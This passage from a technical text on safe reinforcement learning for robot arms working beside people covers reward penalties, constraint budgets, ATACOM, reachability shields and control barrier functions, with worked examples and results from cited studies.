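The penalty needed depends on the layout. If a new rack lengthens the detour from 2.3 s to 4 s, the detour earns only 6.0, so *w* must exceed 2.5. If a crate blocks the detour, the arm can only take the direct route or wait. With a time limit of 5 s, waiting earns −5, so *w* must exceed 13.5. A penalty of 1 would protect the worker in the original layout but not in the other two. Günster (2024) explains in *Handling Long-Term Constraints And Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the learner maximises the sum of its rewards, so a brief violation is worthwhile if it leads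 to enough reward later.

A very large penalty can make the learner stop delivering parts, because even a careful handover sometimes breaks the limit. Suppose this happens in 5% of handovers. The average reward for a delivery by the 2.3 s detour is then 7.7 − 0.05*w*, which is less than the −5 for doing nothing once *w* is above 254. For the 4 s detour, the threshold is 220. Any penalty between 13.5 and 220 would therefore work for all three layouts, but the designer can calculate this range only because the example is simple. On a real robot, finding it usually takes repeated training runs.

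### Contact force in the reward

ContactRL, the system that learned to touch people gently, uses this approach. Its arm takes small objects such as screws from a person's open palm, so the gripper can hardly avoid touching the hand. The learner receives 500 points for reaching the object and loses points for distance until then. On contact, it also receives

w_s(50 − F),

where F is the force on the hand in newtons, 50 N is the safety limit and w_s is a weight. Two smaller terms concern the smoothness of the motion and the size of the steps.

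Mulkana and colleagues write the force term as one formula below 50 N and another above it, but both simplify to this expression. A rise from 10 to 20 N therefore reduces the reward as much as a rise from 45 to 55 N. With the final weight of 2, a contact at 10 N earns 580 points and one at 60 N earns 480. Ignoring the smaller terms, a contact earns less than zero only above 300 N. The reward favors gentler contact but does not make 50 N a limit.

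The preference worked well in simulation once the weights were right. When the arm was rewarded only for reaching the object, 52% of attempts exceeded 50 N. Adding the force term with a weight of 1 reduced this to 13%. A weight of 2 made the arm too cautious until Mulkana and colleagues added the terms for smoothness and step size, which brought violations down to 0.2%. Neither term includes force, so the need for them would have been hard to predict.

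Mulkana and colleagues also compared ContactRL with constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic (SAC-Lagrangian), which both treat safety as a constraint. They tested each method in 1,000 simulated episodes.

| Method | Success | Violations | Mean force | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContactRL | 87.17% | 1 (0.20%) | 9.9 N | 0.50 s |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 55.60% | 1 (0.20%) | 14.8 N | 1.08 s |
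| CPO | 33.33% | 7 (2.41%) | 6.1 N | 0.35 s |

ContactRL succeeded far more often than SAC-Lagrangian but had no fewer violations. The paper's abstract gives the success rate as 87.7%. A single violation is weak evidence for estimating the violation rate. One in 1,000 would be 0.1%, not the 0.2% in the table, and if the true rate were nearly 0.5%, 5% of tests of this size would still show at most one violation. The comparison covers a single task, and other settings for the two constrained learners might have narrowed the difference in success.

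For the test on a real arm, Mulkana and colleagues added a safety filter that limited the gripper's kinetic energy to 0.30 J. Twelve people each took part in 30 handovers, three for each combination of five objects and two positions. The force stayed below 10 N in all 360 handovers and below 7 N in 95% of them.

This is a good result for the policy and the filter together, but it does not show the policy would be safe alone. In simulation, when the policy drew its actions at random, it could not guarantee safety without the filter. The arm was also less accurate than in simulation. Only half of 30 separate reaches ended within 1 cm of the target, and some participants made small adjustments by hand to complete the pickup.

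### A cost with a budget

In a constrained Markov decision process, let k be the cost of a violation and *d* the budget for the total cost. The learner has to

maximise J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

subject to J_k(π) = E[ k₀ + γk₁ + γ²k₂ + … ] ≤ d.

A common way to solve this is to turn the cost back into a penalty and let the software adjust its size. The software trains the policy on r − λk, where λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*. After each round of training, it compares the average cost with the budget and updates the multiplier:

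λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_k(π) − d)).

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. The multiplier rises while the cost is over budget and falls while it is under budget, but never below zero.

Ignoring the discount again, suppose the example cell allows 0.05 violations per delivery, η is 0.1, λ starts at zero, and the learner always finds the best route for the current λ. It first takes the direct route, which causes one violation per delivery, so λ rises by 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 per round. After nine rounds λ is 0.855, which makes the detour better. The violations then stop, and λ falls by 0.005 per round until it is below 0.8 and the direct route is better again. From then on, the learner takes the direct route in one round out of 20.

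The software has found the critical penalty of 0.8 by itself. If the new rack lengthened the detour to 4 s, λ would settle around 2.5. The designer only has to choose the budget, which is also easier for an assessor to judge than a penalty of 0.8 points. But in this example the learner uses the entire budget, because violations save time. A budget of zero does not solve this, because λ could then never fall. Every accidental violation in training would raise it, and the arm might eventually stop delivering, as it does with an excessive penalty.

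The budget also applies only to an average. Günster distinguishes it from two stricter requirements: that no step may break the rule, or that the probability of a violation at each step must stay below a limit. He notes that software cannot enforce the first of these in an environment with random events, and a person who moves unpredictably creates such an environment.

The budget also doesn't hold while the policy is still learning. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* that these methods converge to a safe policy but often break the constraints during training. In the example above, the arm passed too close to the hand in each of the first nine rounds.

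### A budget for each context

For a rule that depends on context, the cost is the violation multiplied by an indicator:

k_t = 1[handover] × max(0, v_t − 0.49).

The indicator 1[handover] is 1 during a handover and 0 otherwise, v_t is the gripper's speed in metres per second, and 0.49 m/s is the handover limit for a blunt part. At 0.60 m/s, the cost is 0.11 during a handover and zero the rest of the time. A designer could instead assign a cost of 1 to every step over the limit, which makes violations easy to count, but then slowing from 0.9 m/s to 0.6 m/s during a handover would not reduce the cost of a step.

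In simulation, the indicator should use the simulator's true context, while the policy should receive the context variable with realistic errors. If the cost used the same variable as the policy, speeding past a person the recogniser had missed would add nothing to the cost. Training would then give the policy no incentive to be cautious when sensor readings are uncertain.

A single violation budget for all contexts can let the learner break rules often in a rare context. Suppose handovers make up 2% of the steps in the example cell, and the learner may break a rule in 1% of all steps. The table shows what could happen in 100,000 steps.

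| Context | Steps | Steps with a violation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover | 2,000 | 400 | 20% |
| Everything else | 98,000 | 98 | 0.1% |
| Total | 100,000 | 498 | 0.498% |

The arm breaks the rule in a fifth of all handover steps, but the total violation rate is only half the 1% budget. Because the total is under budget, the multiplier keeps falling, and once it reaches zero, training no longer penalises violations in any context. The violation rate during handovers could rise to 45% before the total reached 1%.

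The remedy is to give each context *i* its own budget d_i and its own multiplier λ_i. The requirement becomes

expected violations in context *i* ≤ d_i × expected steps in context *i*.

If the budget for handovers is 1%, the 20% in the table is far too high, and the handover multiplier rises however well the arm behaves elsewhere. The knife can have a much lower budget than a blunt part. These budgets are training targets and do not make it acceptable to cut the worker in some handovers.

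If the limit applies to the share of steps that break the rule, the learner can meet it by adding compliant steps without reducing violations. If the arm spent 38,000 additional steps holding still during handovers, the 400 violations would be only 1% of 40,000 steps, and the worker would be no safer. It is better to limit the share of handovers that contain any violation.

Separate budgets need a lot more data. Measuring a violation rate of about 1% to within 0.4 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 2,500 independent handovers. Measuring a rate of 0.1% with the same relative precision takes about 25,000. Rare combinations require far more deliveries. The knife, a passing colleague and a worker reaching past the arm coincided in only 5 of 100,000 deliveries, so collecting 2,500 cases would take 50 million deliveries. If each fact is true in half of the training deliveries,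 as suggested earlier, 20,000 deliveries are enough.

The policy also changes during training, so the software has to keep measuring the violation rate. If a round contains only 50 cases of some context, a single violation moves the measured rate by 2 percentage points, twice a budget of 1%. The multiplier then fluctuates mostly by chance. Averaging over several rounds makes it steadier, but slower to respond when the policy gets worse.

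### Restricting the actions

For some rules, the designer can define the set of actions so that no action breaks the rule. The simplest case is a speed limit, where the policy outputs a number between 0 and 1 and the software multiplies it by the current limit. An output of 1 means 1.0 m/s when nobody is near and 0.49 m/s during a handover, so the policy cannot command a speed above the limit, however large the reward for doing so.

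A minimum distance is harder, since whether a movement is allowed depends on its direction and on how much room is left. ATACOM, short for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold", is a method for such rules. Suppose the gripper has to stay at least 20 cm from a hand at distance *d*. The software introduces a *slack variable* μ for the remaining room, with

d − μ = 0.20 and μ ≥ 0.

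All the pairs (d, μ) that satisfy this equation form the *constraint manifold*, in this case a straight line that ends at μ = 0. The arm obeys the rule as long as the pair stays on this line, so the software permits only movements along it, in the *tangent* directions. It also lets the slack μ change only at a rate proportional to a function α(μ) that is zero when μ is zero. The gripper therefore slows as the slack approaches zero and cannot cross the boundary.

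Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use α(μ) = e^(βμ) − 1, where a lower β gives a wider margin. For a gripper heading straight for a hand at rest, and with a tangent direction of unit length, the resulting speed is

v = u × α / √(1 + α²),

where *u* is the speed the policy asks for. The table gives the result for u = 1.0 m/s and an invented β of 10 per metre.

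| Distance to the hand | Slack | Resulting speed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 30 cm | 1.00 m/s |
| 30 cm | 10 cm | 0.86 m/s |
| 25 cm | 5 cm | 0.54 m/s |
| 21 cm | 1 cm | 0.10 m/s |
| 20 cm | 0 cm | 0 m/s |

Movement parallel to the boundary is unrestricted, so the arm can slide around the hand. The learner can try any action within this space, and ordinary learning algorithms work without a separate cost. But the policy learns to rely on the restriction. In the table, it commands full speed right up to the boundary, so the same software must run whenever the policy controls the real arm.

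A hand can also move independently of the robot. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to people and other moving obstacles by including their measured or estimated velocity. If the hand in the example approaches at 0.3 m/s when the slack is zero, the software adds a movement away from the hand at 0.3 m/s.

A simulated two-armed robot was trained to carry a cup of water past a person without spilling. The simulated person replayed recorded movements and did not react to the robot. A neural network estimated the distance from points on the robot to the person's body. On average, there were about nine collisions during 2 million training steps. That is few for a robot learning by trial and error, but too many to let it learn beside a real person.

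They then ran the trained policy on the real robot in 25 trials, with sugar in place of the water. The person looked at a phone and reached for an object while the robot delivered the cup. The robot succeeded in 96% of trials and had no collisions, though with so few trials this result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true collision rate of up to 11%. The closest approach averaged 18.5 cm, whereas the separation formula stops the arm in the example cell at 36 cm. The trials therefore show that the robot could avoid the person, but not that it kept a protective distance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that safety depends on accurate tracking of the planned motion and on perfect perception, for which they used motion capture.

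Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) prove that the method is safe under several assumptions. The software needs a model of how the robot responds to commands, and the functions that describe the limits must be smooth. The robot must not reach more limits at once than it has independent commands, which is six for an arm with six joints. The motors must also be able to carry out the required movement. If a hand approaches at 1.6 m/s and the arm can retreat at only 1.0 m/s, no permitted action exists and the proof does not apply.

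Changes of context are difficult for ATACOM. When a handover ends, the minimum distance may jump from zero to 36 cm while the gripper is still beside the worker's hand, which puts the arm outside the permitted set. ATACOM's correction term drives the arm back, but it is proven only to bring the arm closer to the set over time, not to get it there before the worker moves. The rule therefore still needs a transition, such as stopping the arm until the worker has withdrawn her hand.

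The two main successors deal with other weaknesses. *Distributional ATACOM*, which Günster developed, learns to predict future violations and how uncertain each prediction is, so the designer does not have to write down the constraint. The arm moves more cautiously when the uncertainty is high. This helps with hazards that the robot must start avoiding long before it reaches the boundary. In three tasks, including air hockey, the method was safer during training than the alternatives and performed at least about as well at the end. However, some violations have to occur during training for the software to learn where the limit is.

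The original method also slows the robot when it moves away from the boundary, which is a problem beside people. In the second-to-last row of the table, a robot commanded to retreat from the hand at 1.0 m/s would move at only 0.10 m/s. Magliano and colleagues fixed this by checking whether an action would bring the robot closer to each limit and ignoring the limits it is moving away from. In simulated air hockey and drone flight, with 15 training runs per method, the robot learned faster and, except early in training, usually committed fewer violations. Violations fell close to zero but not to zero, partly because the model left out some of the motor control. The experiments did not involve people.

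The example cell could apply its rules in all three ways. Speed limits and minimum distances should restrict the set of actions, because the software can calculate them before the arm moves. Contact force depends on what the worker does, so it suits a cost with a budget for each context. A penalty in the reward is good enough for comfort problems such as jerky motion.

### Choosing tasks that cause fewer slowdowns

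An arm that obeys every limit may still wait much of the time because it keeps choosing work next to the person. Two planners from 2025 learn to choose tasks that involve less waiting. Both decide only what the robot does next, while other software protects the person.

In *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025) had an arm place items in one of four boxes while an operator packed and inspected. The arm slowed in steps as the operator came closer. A neural network trained on about 90 minutes of recorded work predicted the arm's average speed over the next 14 s for each possible box, and the arm chose the box with the highest predicted speed. The method uses supervised learning, not reinforcement learning.

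The average task time fell from 24.7 s with random choices to 18.6 s. Choosing the box farthest from the operator's current position hardly helped, at 24.5 s, because the operator had often moved by the time the arm got there. The network does not need the details of the safety settings, which manufacturers often hide from users. If its prediction is wrong, the task takes longer, but the safety function still slows the arm down. The method assumes the operator works in a fairly repeatable way, and in the experiment the operator pressed a button at the start of each operation.

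Liu, de Winter and colleagues in Brussels used reinforcement learning for a similar choice in *A Task-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Task-Motion Planner for Safe Human-Robot Cooperation* (2025). A robot and a person clear blocks from the same table. The learner chooses where the robot should go next, and the robot picks up the nearest block. A motion planner checks the robot's path for collisions with the person's arms and calculates a new path when they block it. The learner earns reward for each block the robot delivers. It loses reward for choosing goals the robot can't reach, for new paths, and for the distance between the chosen point and the block.

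After about 800 simulated episodes, with 20 runs per method, the learner needed fewer new paths and chose fewer blocked goals than random choice, a fixed order, or a simple rule that picked any block within reach. The advantage remained when the simulated arms moved all over the table instead of around one area.

In both cases, the robot benefits from avoiding the context in which the limits apply, as the designer wants. But it can do this only if it has other work. The robot in Brussels had to pick up just 6 of the 12 blocks, so it could leave those closest to the person. Faroni and colleagues also tested a version in which the arm had to fill every box before any was replaced. Average task time in that version was 20.2 s, compared with 24.9 s for random choice, so the improvement shrank from 25% to 19%.

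### Avoiding the handover

The arm in the example cell has to hand over the part, because the worker needs it in her hand. A learner that avoids handovers meets the safety rule by not doing its job. This is the training equivalent of a run that satisfies a conditional rule only because the rule's condition is false.

Suppose the worker asks for 1,000 parts, and the learner may break the handover rule in 1% of deliveries. The table compares four possible policies.

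| Policy | Handovers | Handovers with a violation | Violations per request | Violations per handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts every handover at the usual speed | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 5% |
| Attempts only one in five | 200 | 10 | 1% | 5% |
| Never approaches the worker | 0 | 0 | 0% | Undefined |
| Attempts every handover, more carefully | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 1% |

The second policy meets the budget without making handovers any safer. Setting a budget per handover would rule out that policy, but it would still allow the policy that never approaches, which has no violations because it has no handovers. The learner is likely to settle on avoidance if careful handovers are slow or hard to learn and the reward for completing one is small.

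A controller can also avoid a rule by exploiting its exact condition. If "handover in progress" becomes true when the gripper is within 30 cm of the worker's hand, the arm can wait at 31 cm until she leans forward and takes the part. If the arm has to slow down while a worker is near, it could learn that a sudden movement makes her step back, which lifts the limit.

A falling violation rate can therefore mislead the designer, who should also plot the share of requests that end in a completed handover, the violation rate per handover, and the time the arm spends just outside the condition's boundary during training. If the share of completed requests falls while the violation rate per handover stays the same, the learner is avoiding handovers. A cluster of waiting positions at 31 cm points to the same problem. The designer should also check how contexts end, because a limit that often lifts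 just after the colleague jumps back is a warning sign.

ContactRL's two constrained baselines had success rates of 33% and 56%. These rates might partly reflect avoidance, but they might equally reflect clumsy reaching, and they are not enough to tell which. ContactRL itself strongly discourages avoidance by giving 500 points for reaching the object. As the calculation for 300 N showed, a bonus that large can also outweigh a dangerous contact.

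The designer can correct this more directly by setting a minimum for completed work, such as requiring that at least 95% of requests end in a completed handover. This requirement has its own multiplier, which raises the reward for a handover when the arm completes too few, while the safety multiplier raises the penalty for violations.

The designer can also start some training episodes with the gripper already 20 cm from the worker's hand and the handover under way, so that the learner practices the difficult part before it has learned to stay away. Using a condition that the arm cannot influence leaves the learner fewer ways to avoid the handover. For example, if the worker requests a part with a foot switch, the request stays active wherever the gripper waits, and each unanswered request counts as a failure.

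When training imposes both a safety budget and a minimum for completed handovers, the two multipliers may keep rising together. This usually means the learner has not found a policy that meets both requirements. More training may help, but if it does not, the integrator has to change something else, such as the gripper, the time allowed for a handover, or how the worker receives the part.

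## Correcting unsafe actions while the robot runs

A policy that meets its safety budget still breaks the rule sometimes. If 1% of handovers in the example cell contain a violation and the worker asks for 400 parts in a shift, the arm moves too fast near her hand about four times a shift. The budget also covers only situations like those in training, and a real worker will eventually do something that no simulated worker did. A safety filter deals with both problems by checking each action just before the robot carries it out and changing it if necessary.

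An assessor can examine the filter separately from the policy, and the findings remain valid after the integrator retrains the policy. But the filter relies on the same sensors and context variables as the rest of the system. If the software mistakes the colleague for the worker, the filter will enforce the wrong limit.

### A stop that is always ready

Jakob Thumm, Matthias Althoff and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich have developed a shield for robot arms since 2022. The arm makes a movement only if the software has already verified a complete stop that can follow it. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, describe the procedure:

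1. The policy chooses a target for the joints, and a planner turns it into an *intended trajectory*.
2. The software takes the next short step of that trajectory and adds a *failsafe trajectory*, in which the arm brakes to a standstill along the same path.
3. It calculates the reachable sets of the arm and of every part of the person's body for each short interval until the standstill.
4. If the sets do not overlap in any interval, the arm takes the step. If they do, it carries out the failsafe trajectory from the last check that succeeded.

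Suppose the arm in the example cell is moving at 1.0 m/s straight towards the worker's hand, which is at rest, and the shield checks every 0.1 s. The arm travels 10 cm between checks and another 15 cm while stopping, so the check requires the same 109 cm gap as the separation formula.

| Check | Gap to the hand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 m | Passes, and the arm takes the step |
| 2 | 1.20 m | Passes, and the arm takes the step |
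| 3 | 1.10 m | Passes, and the arm takes the step |
| 4 | 1.00 m | Fails, and the arm carries out the stop from check 3 |

If the hand stays still, the arm stops 85 cm from it. A slow step forward from there would pass the check, so the arm can continue at a lower speed.

The proof of safety is by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. At each later check, the arm already has a verified stop from the previous check. If the new check succeeds, it provides a new verified stop. If the check fails, the arm carries out the old stop and comes to rest again. The arm therefore always has a verified stop, whatever actions the policy proposes.

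The shield has to run much faster than the policy. Ignoring sensor delay, the robot in the example cell needs a gap of 84 cm at full speed if the shield checks every 4 ms, but 135 cm if it checks every 0.2 s, because the gap has to allow for anything the person could do between checks. Thumm and Althoff's policy chose a target five times a second, while the shield checked the motion 250 times a second, taking about 0.5 ms per check. They also let the arm brake five times as hard as it accelerated in normal operation, so it could stop sooner.

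Counting a stationary arm as safe is reasonable for a blunt gripper, but a person can still walk into it. In one of their simulated experiments, about 10% of episodes ended with a person walking into the stationary arm. A stationary utility knife can cut someone who leans into it, so the knife rule in the example cell must also specify where the arm may stop and which way the blade must point.

### From no contact to limited contact

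The 2022 shield allowed no contact with a moving arm, which ruled out handovers. In Human-Robot Gym, released in 2023, Thumm and colleagues therefore gave each of the eight tasks its own safety mode. Six tasks, including joint lifting and hammering, use speed and separation monitoring. The two handover tasks use power and force limiting, in which the shield slows the arm to 5 mm/s before any contact.

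That speed is extremely cautious. At 5 mm/s, an arm with an effective mass of 4 kg has about 0.00005 J of kinetic energy, roughly a ten-thousandth of the limit for blunt contact with a hand. The mode also stays the same throughout a task, so Human-Robot Gym can show whether a policy learns under a given rule, but not what happens when the rule changes halfway through a movement.

SARA shield, which Thumm and colleagues first presented in 2024 and revised in 2025, replaces the fixed speed with the energy limits for clamped and free contact described earlier. For each robot link, body part and time interval, the planned motion passes if one of these conditions holds:

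- contact is impossible;
- contact is possible but clamping is not, and the arm's energy is below the limit for free contact;
- clamping is possible, and the arm's energy is below the lower limit for clamped contact.

One failed interval is enough to reject the whole trajectory. Suppose a 4 kg arm carries an edged tool over the bench at 0.40 m/s, near a hand. The arm's kinetic energy is 0.32 J, which is below the 0.375 J limit for free contact. If the planned stop would bring the tool to within a hand's thickness of the bench at 0.2 m/s, the energy there would be 0.08 J, four times the limit for clamped contact. The arm must therefore slow earlier, even though the first part of the motion was acceptable.

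"Clamping possible" is in effect a context variable, and the shield handles it well. The shield calculates the variable from geometry, without needing a recogniser to infer what the person intends. It does this at every check, about 167 times a second on the real arm, and assumes clamping is possible unless it can prove otherwise.

The earlier comparison of completed motion left out a strong competitor, a method by Haddadin and colleagues that limits speed according to the arm's reflected mass and assumes that the person stands still. With blunt tools, it completed 83.4% of the motion, compared with 92.6% for SARA shield. On the real arm with an edged tool, SARA shield completed 93.7% of its motion, close to its simulated result.

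SARA shield does not distinguish between people who expect contact and people who do not. In the example cell, it would allow the same gentle contact with the colleague as with the worker. This is fairly easy to fix, because speed and separation monitoring is the same check with an energy limit of zero (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025, *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*). The filter could store a table of limits and update it when the context changes. The limit could be 0.49 J for the worker's hand during the handover of a blunt part, and zero for the colleague.

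Switching modes in this way is still largely a research goal. *Safe Human-Robot Interaction Through Machine Learning and Reachability Analysis*, a description of a German Research Foundation (DFG) project that began in 2024, outlines a framework that would switch between several safety modes while the robot works.

### What the proof assumes

The most demanding assumption is that the system measures the position of every body part, with a known maximum error and delay. If the maximum error is 5 cm, the shield starts the hand's reachable set from a ball of radius 5 cm. If a box hides the hand and the tracker reports it 30 cm from its true position, the shield verifies the motion against the wrong set and lets the arm proceed. If the tracker misses a person entirely, the shield has no reachable set for that person.

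Thumm and colleagues used a motion-tracking system in their laboratory. They write that laser scanners or depth cameras could replace it, but the proof would then depend on the error bound of those sensors. That bound must cover the largest error, not the average, because a sensor with an average error of 2 cm can still have an error of 30 cm in one frame, and the arm can injure someone in that frame. Thumm and Althoff note that the shield also works with light curtains, though the arm then moves more conservatively. Light curtains may be more realistic for an integrator without a certified tracker.

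The second assumption is the person's maximum speed. The 2022 shield used 2 m/s for every joint of the body, while SARA shield uses 1.6 m/s for every body part, and the same standard is cited for both. For hands, an integrator should probably use 2 m/s, the standard's figure for reaching.

The arm must also follow its planned path to within a known error, even while braking hard with a heavy part in the gripper. For contact, the earlier assumptions about mapped surfaces and about people not moving into the arm also apply. The proof is valuable because it reduces the question of whether the neural network is safe to a list of conditions that an integrator can measure, but it does not apply to a cell where one of them fails.

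### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function limits how fast the robot may use up its remaining safety margin. *h* is the margin, and the safe set consists of all states where *h* is zero or more. The filter allows an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a setting called the *gain*. When the margin is large, it may shrink quickly. As it approaches zero, the permitted rate approaches zero too, so the robot slows down and does not cross the boundary.

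Suppose the arm must stay at least 0.5 m from a person, so the margin is h = distance − 0.5 m, and the gain is 1 per second. At a distance of 1.0 m, the margin is 0.5 m and the arm may approach at up to 0.5 m/s. At 0.6 m, it may approach at only 0.1 m/s. If the arm always approaches at the maximum allowed speed, the margin halves about every 0.7 s and never reaches zero.

At every step, the filter picks the permitted action closest to the policy's output. If the policy outputs 0.8 m/s towards the person and 0.3 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards the person to 0.5 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The arm therefore curves around the person, whereas the Munich shield would slow the arm along its original path. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), a paper on filters for large robot models, describes barrier functions as fast to compute and minimally invasive.

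For a whole arm, each guarded part needs its own inequality. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, encloses the gripper, wrist and forearm in five ellipsoids and solves all five inequalities together, which takes about 2 ms. The elbow and upper arm have no ellipsoids, so the filter does not guard against collisions with those parts.

The gain must be low enough for the arm to brake in time. With a gain of 10 per second, the arm in the example could still approach at 1.0 m/s with a margin of 10 cm, but it needs 15 cm to stop from that speed, so it would cross the boundary. With a braking rate of 3.3 m/s² and a top speed of 1.0 m/s, the gain should not exceed 3.3 per second, and it should be somewhat lower to allow for the reaction time.

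The person's movement also reduces the margin. If the person in the example walks towards the arm at 0.3 m/s, the arm may approach at only 0.2 m/s. If she walks at 1.6 m/s, the arm has to retreat at 1.1 m/s, which is faster than it can move. No action then satisfies the inequality, so the filter needs a fallback. The Munich shield avoids this problem because it allows for the person's fastest approach and keeps a verified stop available.

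### When the safe set shrinks

Both filters assume that the robot is inside its safe set. A change of context can make this false even if the robot doesn't move. Suppose the minimum distance is 0.5 m while the worker watches the arm, 0.8 m when she looks away, and 1.2 m when the arm holds the knife. The table shows what the barrier function requires when the arm is 1.0 m from her.

| Minimum distance | Margin | Requirement at a gain of 1 per second |
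|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | +0.5 m | Approach at no more than 0.5 m/s |
| 0.8 m | +0.2 m | Approach at no more than 0.2 m/s |
| 1.2 m | −0.2 m | Retreat at 0.2 m/s or faster |

The change to 0.8 m is manageable. If the arm was approaching at 0.5 m/s, it breaks the speed requirement for about 0.2 s while it reacts and brakes. It doesn't cross the new boundary, because even a full stop would leave it 0.91 m away.

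After the change to 1.2 m, the arm is already outside its safe set, so the guarantee that it never leaves the set no longer applies. The inequality only requires the arm to return gradually. At the minimum rate of retreat, the arm is still 7 cm short after one second and 1 cm short after three. Retreating can also be dangerous, because the colleague may be standing behind the arm.

The best remedy is to delay the change until the robot already satisfies the new rules. The software controls when the arm picks up the knife, so it can check the knife's rules before it lets the gripper close. If the worker is within 1.2 m of the rack, the arm waits. The same applies to any change of context that the robot itself causes.

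The filter needs early warning of changes that people cause. A colleague who enters the walkway 3 m from the bench takes almost 2 s to reach it at 1.6 m/s, which is plenty of time for the arm to slow down. A worker who looks away gives hardly any warning. To handle this, the designer could use the 0.8 m minimum all the time and accept a slightly slower arm.

The software can also raise the minimum gradually. If it rises from 0.5 m to 1.2 m at a rate *r*, the margin shrinks by *r* each second even when the arm is still, so the permitted approach speed is αh − r. With r = 0.5 m/s, an arm at 1.0 m has to stop approaching at once and then retreat. When the change ends after 1.4 s, the arm is at 1.32 m and has stayed inside the safe set. However, the minimum is too small for the new context during those 1.4 s, so a gradual change has to finish before the new context begins. It would work well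 before the arm picks up the knife, but it would not help when someone has already stepped into the way.

When the arm is outside its safe set and cannot retreat safely, the usual fallback is to stop it. A stopped arm adds no speed of its own to a collision, but stopping does not restore its distance from the person. If the arm could be trapping someone, the fallback has to release them instead.

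The Munich shield has a similar weakness when the rule changes, because its induction assumes a fixed rule. Suppose the gripper is moving at 0.40 m/s beside the worker's hand when the handover ends and contact is no longer permitted. The next check fails, and the arm carries out its last verified stop. But the shield verified that stop under the handover limit, so the arm may still touch her during the roughly 0.2 s it needs to react and brake.

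With a blunt part and a 4 kg arm, such a contact has at most 0.32 J of energy, which the old rule allowed and which seems acceptable for the worker. To rule it out, the designer would have to verify every stop against any rule that might take effect before the arm is at rest. Because a handover can end at any moment, the no-contact rule would then apply all the time and make handovers impossible. The stricter check would be better saved for cases where the old limit could injure someone, as with the knife.

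### Training with a filter

A filter changes the data the policy learns from during training as well as what the arm does afterwards. Thumm and Althoff trained the same learner in simulation with and without their 2022 shield. A six-joint arm on a table had to reach a target while a simulated person worked at the same table. The person's movements came from one recording of someone walking up and using a wrench.

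In the first experiment, the targets were random. The arm dangerously hit the person in about 20% of episodes without the shield and in none with it. Both learners reached the target in about 65% of episodes by the end, although the one without the shield learned slightly faster. Most of the shielded learner's other episodes ran out of time, usually because the person was blocking the way to the target.

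In the second experiment, the shortest path always led through the person. The learner without the shield hit the person in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about 25% of episodes later on. It never learned to reach the target, apparently because a collision ends an episode and it seldom got far enough to discover a way around the person. The shielded learner did find a way around. Thumm and Althoff also tried a large penalty for collisions, but it did not help.

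The shield made training safer and sometimes more successful, but the experiments used a single recording and varied only the person's starting position and timing. Human-Robot Gym later provided 8 to 15 recordings per task. A shield can prevent a clumsy policy from hurting anyone, but it cannot teach the policy a difficult task. With the shield active, the learners in that study could reach for targets and pick and place objects. They had partial success at handing an object to a person and lifting one together, but failed at taking an object from a person and at stacking blocks together.

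A policy can also come to depend on the filter. If the filter always stops the arm in time, training gives the policy little incentive to slow down by itself, and the arm keeps rushing forward and braking. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that such braking is uncomfortable for people, hard on the machine, and slow to recover from.

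The obvious remedy is a penalty for each intervention, but it is difficult to tune. In one of their tests, with a simulated mobile robot, a penalty of 0.01 had no effect. At 0.1, the robot avoided interventions at all costs and its performance collapsed. They therefore changed the action before the shield had to step in. Their software checks the policy's whole action, followed by a stop, instead of just the next few milliseconds. If the check fails, it can do one of two things:

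- **Replacement** draws random actions until one passes the check. If none passes after a fixed number of attempts, the robot uses a neutral action, such as staying where it is.
- **Projection** looks along the straight line to the intended position and chooses the farthest point the robot can reach without entering the person's reachable set.

The shield still runs underneath, so a poor replacement costs time but does not make the robot unsafe.

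*Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that the shield alone intervened in 2.5% of the policy's steps in a simulated reaching task with a person. Adding either replacement or projection cut this to about 0.25%, or from ten interventions to one in a 400-step episode. Replacement did not reduce performance, and projection reduced it only slightly. A constrained learner with a limit on interventions never found a suitable policy, even after an extensive search for better settings.

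Projection seems more dependable than replacement. In four tests with the mobile robot, it cut interventions sharply, while replacement helped less because random sampling often failed to find an acceptable action. The arm's policy received only the direction and distance to its target and its distance from the person's head, so it could hardly have learned to avoid the person's hands by itself. A policy with more information might benefit less from either method.

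The DFG project plans another way to protect people during training. A conventional controller would run the robot while the reinforcement learner trains in a "shadow mode". The learner would take over only when it is confident of doing better than that controller. This could avoid the clumsy early phase if the learner's confidence is justified.

### Filters for policies that imitate people

Many recent robot policies learn from human demonstrations instead of rewards. A *diffusion policy*, for example, starts with random noise and refines it into a short sequence of actions like those in the demonstrations. Such a policy works best in situations that resemble its training data. A filter that pushes the arm aside can move it into positions that weren't in the demonstrations, and the policy may not recover from them.

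Römer and colleagues designed a filter called PACS to avoid this. It plans a smooth trajectory through the whole sequence of actions and, like the Munich shield, only slows or stops the arm along that path. They also left the arm's speed out of the policy's observations, so that slowing the arm does not produce inputs unlike those in the training data. The table gives their results on a real arm, with 30 runs for each entry. SmolVLA is a small vision-language-action model, which turns images and a text instruction into robot movements.

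| Task | Energy limit | Success without filter | Success with PACS | Time in violation without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks beside a person | 0 J | 77% | 80% | 67% |
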